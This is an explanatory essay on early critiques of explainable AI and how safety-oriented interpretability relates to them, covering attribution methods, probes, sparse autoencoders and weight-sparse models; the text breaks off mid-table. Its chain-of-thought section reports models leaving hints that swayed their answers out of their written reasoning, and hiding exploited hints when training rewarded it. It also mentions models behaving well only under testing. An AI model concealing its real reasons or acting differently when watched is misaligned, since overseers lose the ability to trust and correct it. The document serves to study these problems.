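# Early critiques of explainable AI and what safety-oriented interpretability did with them

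## What input attributions and internal analyses are

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that builds and tests methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. These models turn an image, a sentence or a row of medical data into an answer using numbers, often billions of them, that they learned from examples. Nobody can tell why a model gave an answer just by reading those numbers. XAI became a large field around 2016. Over the next four years, a small group of researchers pointed out that the word "interpretability" had no settled meaning, that people evaluated explanations loosely, and that some of the most popular methods failed simple tests.

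Safety-oriented interpretability, a neighbouring body of work that has grown since about 2020, tries to understand models because advanced AI may do serious harm. Most of it studies what happens inside a network. Its practitioners hope to catch, for example, a model that behaves well only while somebody is testing it. A wrong explanation could have serious consequences, so it matters whether they learned from the earlier criticism, worked out the same lessons independently, or did neither.

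An *input attribution* gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to one output. An *internal analysis* examines or alters the quantities that a network computes between input and output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. They point out that an attribution can show that a word mattered, but not what the network did with it. Most methods of both kinds are post hoc, which means that they explain a model that has already been trained and was not trained to be readable.

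### Scoring the input

The simplest attribution score is a derivative. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear model, which scores a class such as "dog" by a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel counts. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The paper displays the size of each derivative (for colour images, the largest across the three channels) as a picture called the *gradient map*, the original saliency map. Changing a bright pixel slightly would change the class score a lot.

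*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. This is appealing because in a linear model the product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, says the multiplication may also reduce noise in the map. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, report the objection that the input value isn't part of the model, so multiplying by it may make the explanation describe the model less accurately.

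*Occlusion* needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output. The score for a region is the original class score minus the score with the region covered. The user has to choose the size of the cover. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced another saliency method, compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and favoured 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

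*Integrated gradients* comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and the method adds up the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

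The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the full change in output between baseline and input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

They also use a one-variable network to show why the integral is useful. The network is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. The input is $x = 2$ and the baseline is 0.

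- The function is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$.
- Occlusion replaces 2 by 0. The output drops from 1 to 0, so the score is 1.
- Along the path from 0 to 2 the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, the distance is 2, and integrated gradients gives 1.

These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in $x$ at $x = 2$, which is zero. Occlusion and integrated gradients measure the effect of $x$ being 2 rather than 0, which accounts for the whole output. A user who wants to know whether "$x$ was important" has to say which of these they mean.

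*LIME* treats the model as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take one input, say a newsgroup post, and make many altered copies with random words deleted. They run the model on every copy, give more weight to copies close to the original, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results. Formally the explanation is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

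where $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted error of $g$ as an imitation of the model $f$, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. In one demonstration a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME showed it leaning on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

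*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Add the features to the input one at a time, in some order, and note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives; the Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. With $n$ features, and $v(S)$ for the output when the model has only the features in $S$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

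Most models can't run with features missing, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set $v(S)$ to the model's expected output given the known features and named the result SHAP. They proved that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only Shapley values give absent features zero and never lower a feature's score when the model changes to rely on it more. They also found that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if a particular formula replaces the weights Ribeiro and colleagues picked by hand.

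Sundararajan and colleagues also have a uniqueness proof, from different axioms, so a proof of this kind is weaker support for a method than it may seem. Their test case is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with both variables 0 at the baseline and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. The table shows it alongside the flat function above.

| Method | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$ | $\min(x_1,x_2)$: score of $x_1$ | $\min(x_1,x_2)$: score of $x_2$ |
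|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Integrated gradients credits $x_1$ alone, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all the way along the path. Shapley values split the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both variables are present. Occlusion hands out 2 units of credit for an output of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring their own answer to the Shapley one is "somewhat subjective". (LIME has no row because its scores depend on the weighting and the penalty that the user picks.)

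### Looking inside the network

An *activation* is a value that the network computes while turning a particular input into an output. In a transformer, the design used in current language models, each word has a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. For example, the list for the word "Tower" after the tenth layer is an activation.

A *neuron* is a single unit whose activation is one number. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that represents a single concept. Its activation would be high on the word "blue" and near zero on everything else, and turning it up or down would push the output towards or away from blue things. Many real neurons, however, respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

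An *attention head* moves information between words. At each position, it computes a weight for each available position in the text and copies in a weighted mixture of the information there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) uses the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. One kind of head, the induction head, attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt", which helps the model predict "Sally".

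A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a network's activations without changing the network. If a probe can distinguish nouns from verbs using only the activations of layer 5, then layer 5 contains that information, but the network may not use it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites activations in terms of directions which, with luck, stand for one concept each. It turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), trained theirs to minimise

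$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths, which favours explanations that use few features. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary holds the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The SAE could rebuild the activation perfectly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4 and a penalty of $7\alpha$, or from the third alone, with strength 5 and a penalty of $5\alpha$. The loss is lower for the single direction, but the formula does not guarantee that this direction is meaningful within the network.

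A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The "Aunt Sally" trick requires a circuit of two attention heads, because the later head can find the right word only by using what the earlier head has written into the activations.

Claims about circuits rest on interventions. In *ablation*, the researcher replaces a component's activation and records how the output changes. Bereska and Gavves's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zero, mean, random and resample ablation, each named for the replacement value; resample ablation takes that value from another input. If setting a head's output to zero makes the model much less likely to predict "Sally", the head contributed to that prediction.

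*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one word with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the city. If it stays at "Rome", the information was elsewhere, and the researcher tries other layers and words.

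Ablation does to a model's internal components what occlusion does to its inputs. In both cases, the researcher removes a piece, chooses what to put in its place, and judges its importance by the change in output. Criticisms of input attributions can therefore apply to internal analyses, even though they were first made about attributions to pixels and words.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

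*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two virtues of explanations that people easily confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output.

Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses flu, with an explanation that lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. They also recall a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. If the flu model had relied on such an ID, the list of symptoms would seem plausible to a doctor but be false. The useful explanation would be "patient number", however absurd it looked, because that is what the model would have used.

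Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision. The component learns from justifications that people wrote, so it learns to sound like them, but nothing ensures that its justifications reflect how the system made the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it.

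The flu example is easy only because we are told what the model did. With a real network, nobody knows this for certain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers still measure faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Work on internals has the same difficulty. If a researcher reads the sentences that most strongly activate an SAE feature and labels it "sarcasm", the label is plausible, but the researcher needs further evidence before calling it faithful.

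### Telling adoption from rediscovery

Several of the early critiques are *position papers*, which argue about how a field should conduct itself, including what a word should mean or what evidence a claim needs, and may contain no experiments. A methods paper, such as the one by Sundararajan and colleagues, offers a technique and backs it with proofs or experiments. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes Jacovi and Goldberg's paper as a position paper, and *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns, is named after the genre. Norms can change what researchers do, but they are harder to trace through the literature than methods, which have names and software.

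Work is best classed as safety-oriented by its purpose, that is, if its authors or the research programme it belongs to give the risks of advanced AI as a reason for doing it. An author's employer is not a reliable guide, because *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from organisations such as Apollo Research, FAR AI and METR, and from MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv University. The label "mechanistic interpretability" (roughly, explaining a network's behaviour by the computations inside it) is not reliable either. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word "mechanistic", from a strict one that requires a causal claim to a loose one that covers the whole interpretability field. The two communities still overlap. For example, Saphra, who traced the split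 between them, is also an author of Barez and colleagues' safety survey.

Each early standard or warning gets one of three verdicts. Safety-oriented researchers *adopted* it if they practise it and refer to the earlier source. They *rediscovered* it if they began to practise it only after finding the same failure themselves. They *ignored* it if they don't practise it, even if they cite it.

The awkward cases are papers that use a practice without citing a source for it. Authors may have learned the idea from a colleague or a later paper, or may think it too well known to need a reference. They may also know it by another name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for activation patching, and a search for any one of them could miss papers that use the others.

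Researchers also sometimes rediscover earlier results. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that, while preparing their manuscript, they discovered that econometricians had already published an equivalent formulation of Shapley values. Without the footnote, a reader could take the citation to mean that they had built on that work. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise point out that integrated gradients matches a rule for sharing costs that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Calling something a rediscovery therefore requires positive evidence, such as authors reporting a failure as a surprise from their own experiments or later saying that they had missed the earlier work.

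## The dispute over what interpretability means (2016–2020)

The earliest of the critiques is a workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton noticed that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that they didn't share even an unwritten definition, which gave many of the claims a "quasi-scientific character".

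He began by asking why people want interpretability. They usually grade a model by comparing its predictions with the correct answers. If they also want an interpretation, they must care about something the grade doesn't measure. A company that automates hiring, for example, wants productive employees, but it also wants to act ethically and legally, and ethics is hard to write into a formula.

### Five reasons for wanting an interpretation

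*Trust* is the reason people most readily give for wanting interpretability, but Lipton found it hard to define. It could mean confidence that the model will perform well, in which case an accurate model is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It could mean only that people feel more at ease with a model they understand. It could also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If the model fails only where people also fail, relying on it makes nothing worse, but if it fails on cases people find easy, it still needs a supervisor.

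People also hope to learn about *causality*. A model might reveal that thalidomide use is associated with birth defects, and scientists could then test whether one causes the other. But models learn associations, and an association can come from a third factor that nobody recorded.

*Transferability* means that a model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk. Credit scores also break down when borrowers improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, which doesn't make them any better at repaying.

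*Informativeness* is about helping a person decide. Lipton imagines a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, she can't combine that answer with what she knows herself. A diagnostic model that also shows similar past cases gives a doctor more information for the decision, even if the cases reveal nothing about how the model works.

The last reason is *fair and ethical decision-making*. Courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but high accuracy doesn't show that the predictions are free of racial discrimination. European rules proposed at the time would have let people contest such decisions. Lipton inferred that an explanation would then have to contain falsifiable claims.

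A method can meet one of these goals but not another. For example, similar past cases can help the doctor without showing what causes the disease.

### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

Lipton then divided the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation. He found three meanings of transparency.

- *Simulatability*: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
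- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- *Algorithmic transparency*: we understand the training procedure. For a linear model, we can prove that training will arrive at a single solution. There is no such guarantee for deep networks.

Simulatability depends mostly on size. A linear model with many thousands of inputs and an unwieldy list of rules both fail the test, and a compact neural network may do better than either. Decomposability is fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model's inputs also show who is elderly, an infant or immunodeficient. Anyone who read that weight as the vaccine's effect could get the direction wrong.

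The popular belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep ones holds for algorithmic transparency but may fail for simulatability and decomposability. To match a deep network, a linear model often needs inputs that experts have heavily processed by hand, and those inputs are hard to understand. Lipton had seen this in his own work on clinical data, where linear models approached the performance of recurrent networks only with inputs so processed that the models were no longer decomposable. The recurrent networks could use nearly raw inputs, which a doctor could still understand.

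Humans have none of these kinds of transparency. We explain our decisions in words afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Lipton put several machine-learning techniques in the same category: written explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, saliency maps, and lists of similar examples. Their advantage is that they work on an opaque model without making it less accurate. But he warned that a saliency map is valid only very locally, and that changing one pixel may produce a quite different map.

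His main demand was that anyone who claims interpretability should first define the term. If the claim is about transparency, the researcher can show the transparency directly. If it is about a post hoc method, the researcher should state the method's objective and give evidence that the method achieves it. He didn't say how to collect that evidence, which Doshi-Velez and Kim tried to work out a year later. His demand applies equally to the word "mechanistic", which has four uses.

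Lipton's last warning is that developers who tune explanations to please users may end up, deliberately or not, with misleading ones. He pointed to university admissions, where journalists and social scientists had found that praise for an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" often hid racial or gender discrimination because it was a believable reason for the decision.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

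Rudin (2018) went further, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should stop using post hoc explanations in courts and hospitals and build models that need none. She agreed with Lipton that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. In practice, she wrote, an interpretable model is one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject.

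Her central argument is that an explanation either makes the opaque model unnecessary or is wrong in some cases. If it matched everything the original model computes, it would be that model in a form people can understand, and nobody would need the opaque version. If it agrees with the model only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

A model that reproduces another model's outputs doesn't necessarily explain how they were computed. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its journalists fitted a linear model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitating model can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computes without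 it. She thought the output of such models should be called "summaries of predictions".

Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin showed two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, so readers would never notice the similarity.

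The dilemma is strongest against methods that imitate a model, such as LIME, and weaker against explanations that make a limited claim. For example, "The answer changes if you delete this word" can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything about the model. Rudin would fairly call this explanation incomplete, but an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false.

What gives her case its force is the claim that, for many problems, we lose nothing by avoiding black boxes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with the following model, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

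- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS and the short model had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. Anyone can work out the short model's predictions in their head. It predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 30-year-old with the same record. It also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of the entries in COMPAS surveys were wrong, more than half of the surveys would contain an error.

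CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

where the size is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the price of adding one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a fourth rule is worth having only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. This looks simple, but the number of possible rule lists is so large that checking them all could take longer than the age of the universe. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

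Rudin also had a theoretical reason to expect such models elsewhere. She called the set of all models that predict a dataset nearly as well as the best one its *Rashomon set*. Because data are finite, this set is often large and contains models that work in very different ways. A larger, more varied set is more likely to include a simple model. Rudin presented this as an argument about likelihood. It doesn't guarantee that an interpretable model exists for any particular task, or that anybody could find it.

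### Replies about accuracy, scale and need

Lipton had raised the accuracy objection before Rudin wrote. He said that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks, and that a transparent model might win over doctors sooner but help patients less in the long run. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes up the medical case. It compares explainable AI with Rudin's proposal to build interpretable models and with reliabilism, which roughly bases trust in a model on how dependably it gets things right. Grote judges all three by whether they help models to generalise and help doctors and machines to decide together.

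Rudin's evidence was strongest for tables whose columns each have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She reported that the algorithms in a project on New York's electrical grid differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and that interpreting the models and correcting the data brought larger gains. Her evidence for images was more limited. Her collaborators had built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with learned examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and it was about as accurate as the opaque networks it was based on. She conceded that this network was harder to train, that interpretable models take expertise and computing time, and that companies profit from keeping their models secret.

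The scale objection concerns enormous models. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft and Cambridge, thinks explanation may never catch up with the complexity of models, and that we may not be able to expect a reason for every prediction from a model on the scale of a brain. He finds this less worrying than it sounds, because models can be useful even when they and their explanations are wrong. His argument does not directly answer Rudin's. The strictest rule she proposed would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well. Nobody has such a replacement for a large language model, so her rule would permit it, and its users would be left with the explanations she distrusted.

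In *Against Interpretability* (2020), which Pedeferri (2021) summarised under the same title, Maya Krishnan doubts that machine learning needs the concept of interpretability at all. She argues that people who ask for interpretability want something further, such as a justified or non-discriminatory decision, and may be able to get it by other means. Lipton's remarks on trust suggest the same. For instance, we can check whether COMPAS makes more mistakes about one racial group than another by counting the mistakes, without knowing how the score works.

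However, as the ProPublica episode showed, we can't learn whether the score uses race by counting its mistakes. Safety-oriented researchers have a more pressing reason to resist Krishnan's conclusion, since good behaviour is poor evidence about a model that may behave well only when tested. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural measures are not robust to this kind of deception. But they also list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem, so Krishnan's challenge still applies to any given task.

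### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

In Lipton's example of an untrustworthy text explanation, one model played a game and a second learned to imitate the commentary of human players. The second model resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's component that writes justifications.

Current reasoning models write out their reasoning step by step, in a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This arrangement is more promising than the one Lipton described, because the same model writes the reasoning and can use it to reach the answer. Developers would like to check the reasoning for signs of deceit or bad intentions, but that works only if it mentions what influenced the model.

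In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 models with publicly available weights. He used 498 multiple-choice questions: 300 from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then again with each of six versions of a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it.

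Young left one hint out of the main analysis, which only moved the target option to the top of the list. The five written hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. He judged the reasoning in two ways. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "professor said", and three other language models voted on the cases it missed.

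| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
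| Somebody obtained this from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. The models acknowledged cheating more often than they acknowledged deferring to a professor or trying to agree with themselves.

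In the professor's row, nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude found that only about half *relied* on the professor. A model can write "the professor says C, but let me work it out", produce an argument for C and leave the reader thinking that the argument determined its answer. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends on how we define the term, and Lipton made the same complaint about "interpretability".

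The numbers are therefore hard to compare between studies. Young reused an experimental design that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. He reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had swayed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figures for DeepSeek-R1 are 74.8% with Claude as the judge and 94.8% with the other method. He attributes the gap between the studies to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and looser criteria. He also had no human labels to check which judge was right. His study supports the weaker conclusion that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer, but it doesn't establish how often they do so in general.

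Young also searched the chain of thought and the final answer that users see for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Somebody who reads only the answer will therefore usually miss the hint. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a keyword search is too crude to establish that, since a short answer has less room to mention anything.

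*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a good objection to the whole design, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. The professor's opinion might lead the model to give more weight to certain facts, which it then writes down and uses to reach its answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete, but it would still have helped produce the answer.

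*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) offers some evidence about that by measuring which reasoning steps matter. In 100 examples, a cue changed the model's answer in 58, agreed with what the model would have said anyway in 37, and failed to sway it in 5. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that mattered in the first two groups. The number hardly changed in the third, though five examples are too few to rely on. It seems that a model given an answer often keeps writing reasoning it no longer needs. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) similarly reports that when models reached opposite conclusions about the same question, the two pieces of reasoning were still 96% as similar as two that reached the same conclusion. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

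Planted hints are also artificial. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and found its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The misleading names caused the mistake, and nobody had planted them as a test. The researchers also ran this procedure on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, as well as some unfaithful chains of thought.

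Developers may still have good reason to read a model's reasoning. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued that it can help a monitor catch bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation exactly. But he also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young cites Jacovi and Goldberg on the many possible definitions of faithfulness, so at least some of the vocabulary for this concern came from the earlier literature on explanation.

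### Language models trained to be understood

Rudin wanted models designed from the start to be readable by people. OpenAI made the most direct attempt to build such a language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers have fewer paths to trace.

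They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other component frozen at its average activation. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense transformers that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening mark, an early layer computes two numbers. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. A person can work through these steps by hand, so the circuit is simulatable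 in Lipton's terms. It is also decomposable, because its parts have meanings. Both terms apply to the circuit for this task but not to the whole model.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the complete model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than a neat diagram because the explanation could have failed the test.

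A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that weight-sparse models will never reach the frontier. They examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also made it worse at predicting code. Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *must* conflict, and her examples support this for tabular data, but Gao and colleagues measured a conflict in these language models.

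Later results are mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studied 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, most of them chosen because the model gave the next word a high probability. Half of the circuits needed about 12 neurons or fewer to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the full model gave that word. For comparison, removing 11 random neurons from the model barely changed the probability in one example.

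*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined image models that were trained normally and then had weights removed. Their circuits had fewer weights only because the models had fewer overall, and each circuit used at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before. Removing weights from a trained model takes less compute than training a sparse one, but it didn't make these models compute more simply.

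The most serious challenge is a replication. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues, then presented evidence that the extracted circuits don't match what the models compute. If that is right, Rudin's dilemma applies here too. The sparse model was built to be understood, but a circuit extracted from it is a simplified stand-in that can be wrong. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing components at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that small circuits don't capture everything people mean by interpretability.

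They probably weren't following Rudin. Their survey of related work covers sparse autoencoders, circuits and pruning but doesn't mention her. Their purpose also differs from hers, since Rudin wanted courts and hospitals to replace opaque models with interpretable ones. A follow-up post from the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train a special model a downside, which they accept because it makes the circuits clean.

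*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) describes training sparse models alongside dense ones, with translators between the two sets of activations, in the hope of finding a way to study dense models. When the researchers altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to print a single mark where a double one belonged. The paper suggests doing the same for a narrow but important behaviour such as deception. When leogao announced the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

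## The 2017 proposal for evaluation, and tests of explanations on people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed ways to collect the evidence that Lipton had asked for. It defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", so an explanation meets the standard only if people can understand it.

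Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. A typical paper declared that some kind of model, such as a list of rules, was interpretable, and then presented an algorithm for finding good models of that kind. This is reasonable to a point, because people do find short lists of rules easier to read than neural networks, but researchers can't use it to determine whether a model that uses five features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with five examples.

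### When a problem needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought a system doesn't need to explain its decisions if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough to trust the system without an explanation. People accept, for example, that machines sort letters by postal code without giving reasons.

An explanation becomes necessary when the problem is *incomplete*, meaning people can't fully specify what they want from the system. This differs from ordinary uncertainty because engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't do that for a requirement nobody thought to write down. For example, a clinical system might choose treatments that control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to them.

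Doshi-Velez and Kim listed safety as one of five cases of incompleteness, alongside scientific understanding, ethics, mismatched objectives and trade-offs between objectives. Engineers can't test a complex system on every input or list every situation in which it might fail, so an explanation may expose a problem that the tests missed. On safety, they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), co-written by Chris Olah, who later became a central figure in mechanistic interpretability.

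### Three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
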